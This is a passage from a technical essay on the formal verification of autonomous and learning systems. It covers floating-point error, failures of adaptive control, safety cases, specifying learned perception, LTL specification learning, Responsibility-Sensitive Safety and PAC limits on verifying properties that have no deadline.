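Computer arithmetic is a case where the model is wrong in a known way. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle gives the example of a short Java procedure that adds 1 to a whole number. The result is larger than the input unless the input is 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the 32 bits Java uses. In that case the result is −2,147,483,648. Most verification tools let engineers reason with ordinary whole numbers anyway, because the proofs are easier and programs rarely reach the limit. Hähnle replies to Fetzer that a program is a mathematical object that we can prove things about, but only together with a stated context of use. He accepts that Fetzer's criticism applies if nobody states the context.

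Neural networks have a similar problem with fractions, because most proofs about them assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

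In exact arithmetic, both results are 1. If a network contained this sum, a tool could prove that its output is always at least 0.5, but a computer that adds in the first order would output 0.

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, so they matter only when the proof holds by a very small margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard searched for such cases. They found images for which a verifier had proved that no small change would alter the network's answer, then constructed small changes that altered it.

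Engineers can close this gap with more mathematics. If they prove that rounding never shifts the output by more than 0.0001, they can establish y ≤ 1.5 for the real computer by proving y ≤ 1.4999 for exact numbers. The bound is harder to calculate because it has to cover every order in which the hardware might add. But people designed floating-point arithmetic and published its rules, so engineers have a complete description to reason from, which they don't have for something like a wet road.

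### Adaptive controllers that were proved stable

Adaptive control is a more serious case, and the proved system also learned. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. Engineers began developing them in the 1950s for the autopilots of fast aircraft, because these aircraft meet too wide a range of conditions for fixed settings. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that an early method for adjusting the settings could make a system unstable. Researchers then looked for methods that they could prove stable. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), full proofs became available at the end of the 1970s, "under some ideal conditions".

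A simple cruise control shows how such a proof works. Let y be the difference between the car's speed and the speed it should hold, and assume that

dy/dt = ay + u

where u is the controller's correction and a is a constant that nobody knows. The controller sets u = −θy, so a larger θ means a stronger correction, and it raises θ at the rate y² for as long as there is an error. Now consider the quantity

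V = y² + (θ − a − 1)²

The rate of change of V is 2y(ay − θy) + 2(θ − a − 1)y², which simplifies to −2y². V therefore never increases, so neither y nor θ can grow without limit, and the speed error goes to zero. V is a certificate, like the margin in the braking proof. The result holds for every value of a, so the controller has a formal guarantee even though it learns θ while driving.

The equation assumes, however, that each correction takes effect at once. Suppose a is 0 and each correction passes through the throttle and then the engine, both with a time constant of 0.1 s. The car then holds its speed only if θ stays below 20. Above that value, the corrections arrive so late that they make the error worse, and the speed swings further and further from its target. In the model without a lag, no value of θ is too high, so the proof gave the engineers no reason to limit it.

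Noise in the speed sensor is enough to push θ past 20. The controller raises θ by the square of the measured error, which is never negative, so small fluctuations in the reading keep increasing θ even while the car drives almost perfectly. Once θ exceeds 20, the speed starts to swing, which makes θ rise faster.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found this kind of weakness in the adaptive algorithms of the time. They studied systems with output disturbances and with fast dynamics that the model omits, such as the lag in the example. They showed that the error equations contain two operators with infinite gain, meaning that no fixed multiple of the input's size limits the size of the response. A command that oscillated steadily at certain frequencies could therefore destabilize a controller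 that had a valid stability proof.

The assumption that failed was that the engineers had written down equations of the right form. The proofs allowed for unknown numbers in those equations, such as a, but learning the numbers could not correct a missing lag.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two ways in which later researchers repaired the theory. Some kept the old adjustment rules but required commands that vary enough to reveal the parameters' true values, so that the settings do not drift. Others changed the rules. In the cruise-control example, the engineers could stop θ from rising above 15, and the car would remain stable despite the lag and the noise. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) applies a limit of this kind, called projection, to systems whose model has a single state variable. It proves that all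 signals stay bounded for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the example Rohrs and colleagues used.

The repaired proofs still depend on assumptions, though weaker ones. For example, a limit of 15 works for lags of 0.1 s, but with lags of 0.2 s the car would become unstable at 10. Making the results practical also took a long time. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* notes that researchers laid the foundations in the early 1980s, but useful figures for how much unmodelled behaviour an adaptive system can tolerate remained an open problem.

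This episode supports the fourth view's main premise, because the controllers could fail even though the theorems were valid. It does not support giving up proofs, because the theorems stated the assumption that failed, which let researchers identify it and respond by proving theorems that assumed less.

### Three assumptions that fail on the road

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) identify three assumptions behind typical safety proofs for vehicles and robots, and argue that all three do not hold in real autonomous systems.

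One assumption behind these proofs is that the system already has the facts it needs in symbolic form, such as the position of every relevant obstacle to within a known error. A braking proof, for example, takes the distance d to an obstacle as given, but a real car must first detect the obstacle from camera images and laser readings.

Another assumption is that the designers know how every agent, including other drivers, makes decisions. The model may list several possible actions without predicting which one a driver will choose, but the list has to be complete. If the model only lets the car ahead brake or hold its speed, the proof does not cover a driver who reverses.

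The last assumption is that the equations of motion predict the effects of each action accurately enough. This is false for the braking car in rain, and it was false for the cruise control because its equations left out the lag.

Fulton and colleagues would still keep the proofs, but they propose writing down the assumptions and checking them continually during operation. They reject relying on statistics alone because gathering enough evidence for a self-driving car would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and even a slight change to the car would mean starting again.

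They tried part of this in a video game, Road Runner, where the player must avoid a car and a coyote. Their program finds both by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures, then permits only moves that a safety rule allows. The comparison supplies the symbolic facts, but nothing guarantees that the program recognises the coyote. That may not matter much in a game with a handful of fixed images, but recognising objects is most of the problem on a real road.

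Fulton and colleagues also considered what a system should do when it finds that an assumption is false. Penalising the learner for proposing unsafe moves made it perform worse and did not keep it away from danger. A version that learned the effects of its own actions produced much better safety rules than those its designers had supplied. They call these experiments exploratory, but favour the second approach, in which the system builds a new model and then a newly proved controller. This approach has the same difficulties as the third view with bounding a learned model's error.

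### Safety cases, testing and monitoring

Most people who hold the fourth view want to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers commonly do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

For the braking car, the main claim might be that on at least 95% of drives, on dry roads and at speeds up to 20 m/s, the car stops short of any stationary obstacle that its camera detects at least 45 m away. The proof shows that the car can brake to a stop within 40 m if the brakes supply 5 m/s², and track tests support that braking figure. The car may travel 2 m before it reacts, and calibration drives indicate that the camera's distance error is at most 1.4 m on 95% of drives. These distances add up to 43.4 m, which leaves a margin of 1.6 m. A rain sensor monitors whether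 the road is dry. An investigator who later doubts the conclusion can examine each of these items separately.

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue for a similar mixture in the design of the system itself. They consider autonomous systems too complex for traditional engineering based on models alone, but they also reject systems that learn the whole task, from sensor input to steering, because nobody can rigorously validate such systems or explain their decisions well enough for critical uses. In their hybrid design, neural networks interpret the images and signals, which they do better than any other technology. The system uses the results to update an explicit model of its surroundings, including the position and speed of each vehicle and pedestrian. A model-based part then chooses goals and plans actions, so engineers can analyse those decisions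 even though they cannot fully analyse the network.

Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess such a system as a whole. If Smith is right, the testing has to include real roads, because a simulation cannot reveal what its own model omits. Sifakis and Harel also describe a trend away from establishing correctness at design time and towards checks during operation.

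A runtime monitor can test the assumed deceleration of 5 m/s² only when the car brakes hard. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², it slows in the same way on a dry road and on a wet one that allows at most 3 m/s². The monitor therefore provides no evidence about the assumption until the car depends on it. A rain sensor gives an earlier warning, but only of the one danger the engineers anticipated. A similar sensor at the Greenland station would have helped only if its engineers had thought to check for the moon.

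Critics object that a safety case can be as unclear as the test results it was meant to improve on. If its main claim is that the car is "acceptably safe", no observation could show that the claim is false. After a crash, the manufacturer could answer that acceptable safety never meant no crashes. More test drives would make the document longer without making clear what they are evidence for. Topcu and colleagues hold that all assurance depends on context, and they consider it critical to state explicitly what an assurance argument does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to changes in that context.

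This objection does not count against safety cases with precise claims, but it means they cannot replace specifications. Testing needs specifications too. Sifakis and Harel note that existing methods for testing hardware and software pursue well-defined objectives, and that engineers would have to formalise what counts as success before applying them to autonomous systems. In the braking example, the figures for speed, distance and deceleration are exact, but the claim covers only obstacles that the camera "detects". Because the camera network still has no specification, a car that hit a pedestrian its camera had missed would not have violated the claim.

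## Can correctness be defined for tasks learned from examples?

The rule "stop before any pedestrian" has a clear logical form: whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them. But nobody can write a rule that determines from pixels whether a pedestrian is in the path, so engineers train a network on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The lack of such a rule also makes it hard to define a "correct" camera network.

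The four views begin to differ on this question. A proof needs a specification, and people who hold the first or third view expect engineers to write one. People who hold the second view count errors, so they need a right answer for every input. Those who hold the fourth view add that even an exact specification may not express what people want.

### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the learned component may not need a formal specification. They would specify the whole system instead, for example by requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This rule does not mention images or pedestrians, so after a collision investigators can establish that the car broke it without checking what the camera network reported. A car that hits a pedestrian its camera missed has violated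 this specification but not the claim in the safety case.

A rule for the whole car also shows which camera errors matter. If the car travels 2 m before it reacts and needs 40 m to stop, the network has to detect a pedestrian at least 42 m away. Missing the same person at 100 m does no harm, nor does mistaking them for a cyclist if the car also brakes for cyclists.

The rule for the car defines failure, but it does not describe which images contain an object, and engineers need that description to prove that the network reports every object by 42 m. "Every object" is also too broad, because a car that kept its distance from drifting plastic bags would brake constantly. Once engineers exempt harmless objects, or give pedestrians priority at a crossing, the rule again depends on what "harmless" and "pedestrian" mean. Seshia and colleagues accept that a specification of the component's inputs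 and outputs is useful for testing it, but they think it need not be exact and that engineers could infer a "likely specification" from examples of behaviour.

### Specifying part of the task

Engineers can also specify a property that a good network should have, without defining the whole task. The usual choice is robustness to small changes in the input, which verification tools checked for the traffic-sign classifiers. If N(x) is the network's answer for image x, the requirement is

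N(x + r) = N(x) for every change r up to a given size

This requirement is exact, but a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it. It also covers only images very similar to one the engineers already have. It rules out one kind of mistake but does not determine the right answer for x, which has to come from another source.

In machine learning, the definition of correctness usually comes from the labels, which serve as the specification. A network is correct on an image if it gives the same answer that people gave. This defines correctness only for the labeled images. Suppose two networks agree with all of a million labels but disagree about whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and none of the labeled images shows such a person. By the labels alone, both networks are correct. An engineer who prefers one of them is relying on their own understanding of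 the word "pedestrian".

### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

Another option is to have a program search for the rule behind the examples and write it in logic, so that people can read it and a model checker can use it. Given recorded runs that someone has sorted into good and bad, the program looks for the shortest LTL formula that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones.

Suppose there are three runs, each with three moments, and the record shows whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the car is braking. In one good run, a pedestrian appears at the second moment and the car brakes at that moment. In the other good run, no pedestrian appears and the car never brakes. In the bad run, a pedestrian appears at the second moment and the car never brakes. Both of these formulas fit all three runs:

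always (pedestrian → braking)

always (pedestrian → eventually braking)

The two formulas above disagree about a car that brakes one moment after the pedestrian appears. This run is a violation if the car must brake at once, but acceptable if it only has to brake eventually. A preference for short formulas would favour braking at once, but it would not rule out "At the second moment, if there is a pedestrian, the car is braking", which is just as short and also fits, although it requires nothing at any other moment. A demonstration of late braking would separate the two formulas above, but only after a person had decided whether to call it good or bad.

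*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends this kind of search to records with errors. The program assumes that at most k entries in each run are wrong. It lists every version of the run that differs from the record in up to k entries, and requires the formula to fit at least one version of each run. In the example, each run has six entries, so for k = 1 there are seven versions. If the brake sensor had failed in the good run with the pedestrian, the record would look like the bad run. But one of its seven versions would show the car braking at the right moment, so the program could still learn the right rule. The user can also let the program ignore a share of the runs, up to a quarter in some of the tests.

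This tolerance has two drawbacks. A larger k gives each run more versions, so more formulas fit. The user also has to know in advance how many entries might be wrong.

To test the method, Fahim and colleagues generated runs from a known rule, corrupted them at random and compared the learned formula with the original. One rule was for air conditioning: whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, the program instead learned that whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied. Six further tests used common patterns of temporal logic. None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to the true one, and the differences matter:

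| True rule | Learned rule | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Always, if the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step | Always, if the cooling is on, the room is occupied | Accepts a hot, occupied room with no cooling |
| Always, once q is true, p is true from then on | Always, if q is true, p is true at that moment | Accepts runs where p later becomes false |
| p is never true | p is false at the first moment | Accepts runs where p becomes true later |
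| p is eventually true | p is true at the first moment | Rejects runs where p becomes true later |

Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, but note that their formulas were generally closer to the true rules than those from an existing method, which often found no relationship over time. This is progress, but an engineer who verified an air-conditioning controller against the learned rule could still approve one that never provides cooling.

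Better data would not remove all the ambiguity. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) start from complete probabilistic models of good and bad behaviour instead of recorded runs. From models of a robot in an office, their method could learn that the robot should fetch coffee and then reach the office with probability at least 0.9, and avoid the decorations with the same probability. But they note that the shortest formula that fits may not be unique.

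### Translating requirements with language models

People can often state a rule in English but not in logic. Large language models can translate it for them. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then judged by hand whether each of the 450 formulas kept the requirement's meaning. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of single attempts, Gemini 3 Pro on 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%, and the weakest model, GPT 5-mini, on 63%. All six models date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

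The models always correctly translated one requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated as hard, probably because its wording followed the structure of the logic. They did worst on a short requirement that let operators override an automatic mode except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. A typical wrong formula required override to be available when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did, so a system that always allowed override would satisfy the formula.

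Other studies report much lower rates. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on aerospace requirements, and 49 of the model's 112 formulas were correct. The paper calls formulas with valid grammar but the wrong meaning "silent failures". *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a specification language that Amazon and Microsoft have used. At best, 26.6% of the specifications had valid grammar and 8.6% had the right meaning.

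These rates are not comparable, because the languages, requirements and criteria for success differ. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), 95.8% of the generated formulas were grammatically valid, but only 34.7% exactly matched the reference answer. Many of the others correctly expressed the same requirement in a different way, so the share of correct formulas was higher than 34.7%.

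*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests using a model checker to compare two candidate translations by searching for behaviour that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two braking formulas, the search would find the run in which the car brakes one moment late. An engineer who cannot read LTL could then judge whether that run is acceptable. This would make translations safer, but even a perfect translation of "stop before any pedestrian" would not define "pedestrian".

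### When the rules conflict

Even requirements with clear terms may be impossible to meet together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore. One official driving handbook advises drivers to leave a metre of space when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a double white line. Suppose a parked van leaves 2.3 m of free lane beside such a line, and the driverless car is 1.8 m wide. If the car leaves a metre of space, it crosses the line by 0.5 m. If it stays in its lane, it passes only 0.5 m from the van. It could obey both rules by waiting behind the van, perhaps for hours. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define correctness only relative to the desired properties, so if those include reaching the destination, no behaviour is correct.

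*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes rulebooks, which solve this problem by ranking the rules. Each rule has a score for how badly a journey violates it, such as how far the car crosses the line. Engineers then decide which rules take priority. If "leave a metre" ranks above "stay in lane", the car should cross the line by 0.5 m and no more. If the ranking is reversed, the car should stay in its lane and pass the van with less than a metre between them. A journey is correct if no available alternative ranks higher, even if the journey breaks some rules. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked, in which case either choice may be acceptable.

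*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the idea. In its example, avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. The paper also proposes learning some details from data, such as how much space to leave around an obstacle. It argues that the car could adapt in this way without ever compromising safety, even if someone had tampered with the data, because the safety rules stay at the top. This holds for the ranking, but a car can apply the rule against collisions only to people and objects it has perceived.

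Rankings could also improve how engineers train perception. Wongpiromsarn's project *CAREER* aims to train perception networks on safety objectives taken from a rulebook. Such an objective could give far more weight to missing a pedestrian in the car's path than to missing one on a distant pavement, whereas an ordinary error rate weights both mistakes equally.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

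The most detailed attempt to define correct driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires that a car never cause a collision, and uses explicit formulas to define what counts as causing one. It does not require that the car never have a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from driving into it. The formulas are the paper's interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

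For a car that follows another at speed v, while the car ahead moves at speed w, the safe distance is

d = τv + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms are the stopping distance from the earlier condition for accelerating, except that τ is now the following car's response time. The last term is the distance the car ahead still covers if it brakes at B, the hardest braking other drivers have to allow for.

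If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 m. When the gap is shorter, the following car must brake at b or harder after its response time. The car ahead must not brake harder than B. Whoever breaks these rules is responsible for a resulting crash. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the other car hits it despite responding properly, the car ahead is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions occur if all road users follow the full set of rules, which also covers junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

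The proof cannot determine the value of B. If B is very large, the following car must assume the car ahead can stop instantly, and the safe distance in the example rises to 54 m. If B is small, traffic flows better, but more drivers brake harder than the model assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these numbers. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS widely adopted and its distances intentionally conservative. RSS also ranks its rules. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, a car should cross a lane marking to avoid a crash if doing so does not cause another.

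RSS defines correct decisions for a car that has accurate information about its surroundings. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the perception system does not detect the car ahead, there is no guarantee that the autonomous car will follow even the rule against hitting someone from behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing statistically, and they separate errors that affect comfort from errors that affect safety. For comfort, they judge the sensors by the decisions that result. Let s be the true situation and Q(s, a) a score for how good action a is in it. The sensing system is PAC if

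P(Q(s, action chosen from sensor data) ≥ Q(s, best action) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of situations in which the car may choose an action more than ε worse than the best one, whereas in the usual definition of PAC it is the chance of a misleading sample. The advantage over an ordinary error rate is that an error's size alone does not determine how much it counts. For example, a sideways error of 5 m in locating a stationary car 150 m ahead is only about 3% of the distance. But it can determine whether the system places that car at the roadside or in the self-driving car's lane, where it would have to brake.

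To be safe, the sensing system must neither miss a real danger nor report a false one. The target is at most one accident from such errors in a billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separately engineered subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp², where c is how many times as often two subsystems fail together as independent ones would. If the errors are independent, c is 1, and p = 10⁻⁵ gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. They conclude that about 10⁵ examples for each subsystem would be enough, instead of 10⁹ for the whole system. But if c is 100, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 60 times the target.

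### What a PAC guarantee presupposes

The sensing formula contains s, the true situation, so engineers can use it only if they know what was really on the road. They can calculate the error that Bensalem and colleagues define only if each input x already has a right answer f(x). Error in every PAC guarantee is measured against labels or a specification, so engineers need a standard of correctness beforehand and cannot get one from the guarantee.

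Suppose two companies test the same network on the same images. One tells its labellers to count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, and the other as a cyclist. The network might have an error rate of 0.2% by one standard and 1.5% by the other. Both companies could state a valid PAC guarantee, and no amount of data would show which had defined the task correctly. If both had told their labellers to ignore people in wheelchairs, the network could meet either guarantee while a car using it drove into wheelchair users. Reducing ε and δ would only strengthen the guarantee that the network follows the labelling instructions.

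People who hold the second view can reasonably reply that agreement with human judgement on a defined population is itself a standard of correctness. "Pedestrian" is an ordinary word, and the people who use it competently are the highest authority on its meaning. Engineers can specify the population, such as all images that cars of a certain type record on German roads in daylight, and the labelling procedure, such as a majority vote of three trained labellers who watch the whole video. f(x) is then the answer that this procedure would give for image x, and the claim that the network's output differs from f(x) on at most 1% of images is either true or false. RSS also relies on human judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to match how people interpret the law, and they measure the accuracy of sensing on data recorded from human drivers.

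This reply refutes the claim that learned tasks have no definition of correctness, but its standard is less precise than a formula because labellers disagree about some images. If a second team of three would reverse 1% of the majority decisions, an error rate of 0.1% partly reflects who was on the team. The labellers can also all be wrong about the road. If a person in dark clothes is invisible in the video, all three will answer "no pedestrian", and a network that gives the same answer is correct by this standard. The car may still hit that person, so engineers also need a rule for the whole car that counts the collision as a failure regardless of the labels.

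A standard of this kind also limits what anyone can prove. A verification tool can check a condition such as d > v²/2b for every speed and distance at once because it has the formula. It has no formula for f, whose values engineers can learn only by asking people about individual images. So engineers can estimate how often the network disagrees with human judgement, but they cannot prove that it never does.

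## Can finite data show that a system will never fail?

"The car never touches an obstacle" has an exact meaning, even if nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. But engineers cannot establish it from any amount of data fixed in advance without assuming something about the brakes, the road or other drivers. This is true even if they accept a probably approximately correct (PAC) result instead of certainty.

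*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a repeatedly tossed coin. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if the coin has any chance of landing heads, and 0 otherwise. A coin that can't land heads would produce a long run of tails, but a coin that lands heads once in a million tosses would usually produce one too.

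If a car has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each decision and makes ten decisions a second, its chance of crashing is 0.005% within five seconds, about 3.5% within an hour, and 100% if it drives forever. For a car that cannot crash, all three figures are zero. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) trace the problem to the fact that a small change in a transition probability can completely change what happens in the long run, even though it has little effect within a fixed number of steps.

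### Two environments that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved the general result that an LTL specification is PAC-learnable if and only if it is a finite-horizon property. A specification is PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds a near-optimal controller with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP. The number of samples the algorithm uses may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. A controller is near-optimal if its probability of meeting the specification is within ε of the best that any controller could achieve.

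The argument uses two MDPs with the same three states, g, h and q. The system starts in g, where the learner chooses between two actions. In one MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to q with probability p. Otherwise, the system stays in g and the learner can choose again. In the other MDP, the effects of the two actions are swapped. In both, once the system reaches h or q, it stays there.

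Let the specification be "eventually h". In the MDP where action 1 leads to h, a controller that always chooses action 1 succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because it can repeat the action until it reaches h. In the other MDP, the same controller ends up in q with probability 1 and never succeeds.

The learner cannot tell which MDP it is in until it sees the system leave g. In N steps, the chance of seeing this is at most

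1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the probability of leaving g at each step, is 10⁻⁶ and the learner takes 100,000 steps, it has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the system leave g. In the other 90.5% or so of cases, the system stays in g throughout, and the learner can only guess whether it would ever leave.

Mixing the two actions does not help. Yang and colleagues show that any controller's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so a controller that tosses a coin at every step succeeds half the time in each. The best controller for each MDP always succeeds, so for any ε below 1/2, no controller is near-optimal in both. A learner that has never seen the system leave g therefore fails in at least one of the MDPs with probability 1/2 or more. To keep the total risk of failure below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

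N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 10⁻⁶. Since p can be smaller still, no fixed number of samples is enough for every MDP. The bound holds even if the learner can try any action in any state at any time, as it could in a simulator.

The specification "never q" is just as hard to learn in these two MDPs, because the system avoids q forever only if it keeps trying the action that leads to h. The theorem therefore excludes "never crash". No finite set of runs can confirm that specification, although a single run can refute it.

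### Every specification without a deadline

To extend the result to all other LTL specifications, Yang and colleagues look for infinite runs in which no finite number of steps settles whether the specification is satisfied. Suppose a car drives round the same block forever without crashing. This run satisfies "never crash", but after any number of laps the car could still crash and violate it. The same run violates "eventually stop", but after any lap the car could still stop and satisfy it. Yang and colleagues call such runs uncommittable and prove that every LTL formula has at least one unless it is a finite-horizon property.

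They then build the two MDPs around this run. While the system is in g, it goes round the loop. For "never crash", h means staying in the loop forever and q means crashing. For "eventually stop", h means stopping and q means staying in the loop forever. In both cases, the system meets the specification exactly when it reaches h, so the earlier bound applies.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two MDPs, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal controller. A user who did not know p could not have told from the number of samples whether an algorithm had enough to reach that 90% chance.

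### Certificates from samples

Engineers who already have a controller only need to verify it. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, asked whether samples are enough to verify that a fixed controller reaches a target with probability 1, for example that a robot eventually delivers its package.

The usual certificate for this specification is a ranking supermartingale. It is a function V that gives every state a number of at least zero, such that for some fixed c > 0,

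V(s) ≥ E[V(next state)] + c

for every state s outside the target. V works like a measure of the remaining distance. It falls by at least c per step on average and cannot fall below zero, so the system cannot avoid the target forever. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the controller reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. The average number of steps to the target is then always a valid choice, since it falls by exactly 1 per step. Systems with continuous states are harder to certify. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (2025) constructs a polynomial system that reaches its target with probability 1 but has no polynomial certificate, even though its equations are fully known.

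In a simple version of a three-state example from Akshay and colleagues, a robot drives to a door, waits there, and goes through when it opens. The door opens with probability r at each step of waiting. If r is 0.001, the average number of steps to the target, V, is 1,001 at the start, 1,000 at the door and 0 beyond it. When the robot is at the door, the expected value of V one step later is 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, which is 1 lower, as required.

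If r is zero, the robot waits forever and there is no certificate. Until the door opens, the samples look the same in both cases. To see it open with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 samples if r is 0.001 and 3 million if r is 10⁻⁶. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn certificates from a number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP.

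The proof wrongly assumes that a learner cannot produce a correct certificate before it has seen the door open. A learner could guess the values 2, 1 and 0, which form a valid certificate for every r above zero because the expected value at the door falls by r per step. A slightly different example closes this gap. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and a target. It moves either from A to B to the target or from B to A to the target, and each move has probability r per step. A certificate must give the higher value to whichever state comes first. Before the first move, a learner cannot know which state that is, so any guess is wrong for one of the two possible machines.

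Checking a certificate is no easier. The values 2, 1 and 0 are a valid certificate if the door opens once in a million steps but not if it never opens, and a checker would need millions of samples to tell these cases apart. A simple program can usually check a certificate, but not here, because the check depends on unknown probabilities.

### Adding a deadline or discounting the future

The easiest remedy is to add a time limit, such as replacing "never crash" with "no crash within an hour". Every specification of this kind is PAC-learnable. The theorem also does not apply to the statistical claims of the second view, because each test drive ends after a finite time.

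Longer deadlines make learning more expensive. According to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the number of practice runs needed to learn a near-optimal controller from rewards grows in proportion to

SAH³/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. Doubling the length of the runs therefore takes eight times as many of them. Going from five seconds to an hour, at ten steps a second, multiplies the number by 373 million. Tests of a frozen controller avoid this growth, because 299 error-free drives support the same claim about the failure rate per drive whether each lasts five seconds or an hour.

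A result about a system's first hour of operation does not show that the system will work in the second hour. Suppose a controller counts its steps in a signed 32-bit integer and fails when the count passes 2,147,483,647. At ten steps a second, it would fail after 6.8 years of continuous operation, and it could pass every test shorter than that.

Discounting, which Delgrange favours, removes the deadline but can change which controller is best. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal shrinks by 1% with each step, and a robot can choose between two routes. A shortcut reaches the goal in 10 steps but fails one time in ten, while a longer route always reaches it in 50 steps. The shortcut scores 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81 and the longer route 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, so discounting favours the route that sometimes fails. A discount of 0.1% per step would favour the reliable route, but the same problem would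 arise in a larger building. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves the best controller, or even a nearly best one.

### Assuming that no event is too rare

The lower bounds on the amount of data needed have no limit because the decisive event can be arbitrarily rare. Many researchers therefore assume a known minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. If p_min is 0.001 and a learner tries an action about 3,000 times without ever reaching a particular state, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never leads there. Without the assumption, the transition could still be possible with a probability below 0.001.

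Perez and colleagues developed an algorithm that can learn a controller for any LTL specification if it knows how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. They first combine the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the specification. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It counts what happens each time it takes an action in a given state, and treats the action as known there once it has tried it k times.
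2. It builds a model in which known actions have the probabilities it observed, and every unknown action leads straight to success.
3. It computes the best controller for this model and runs it in the real environment for T steps. The controller tends to try unknown actions because the model makes them look attractive.
4. It repeats these steps until the controller can no longer reach an unknown action within T steps.

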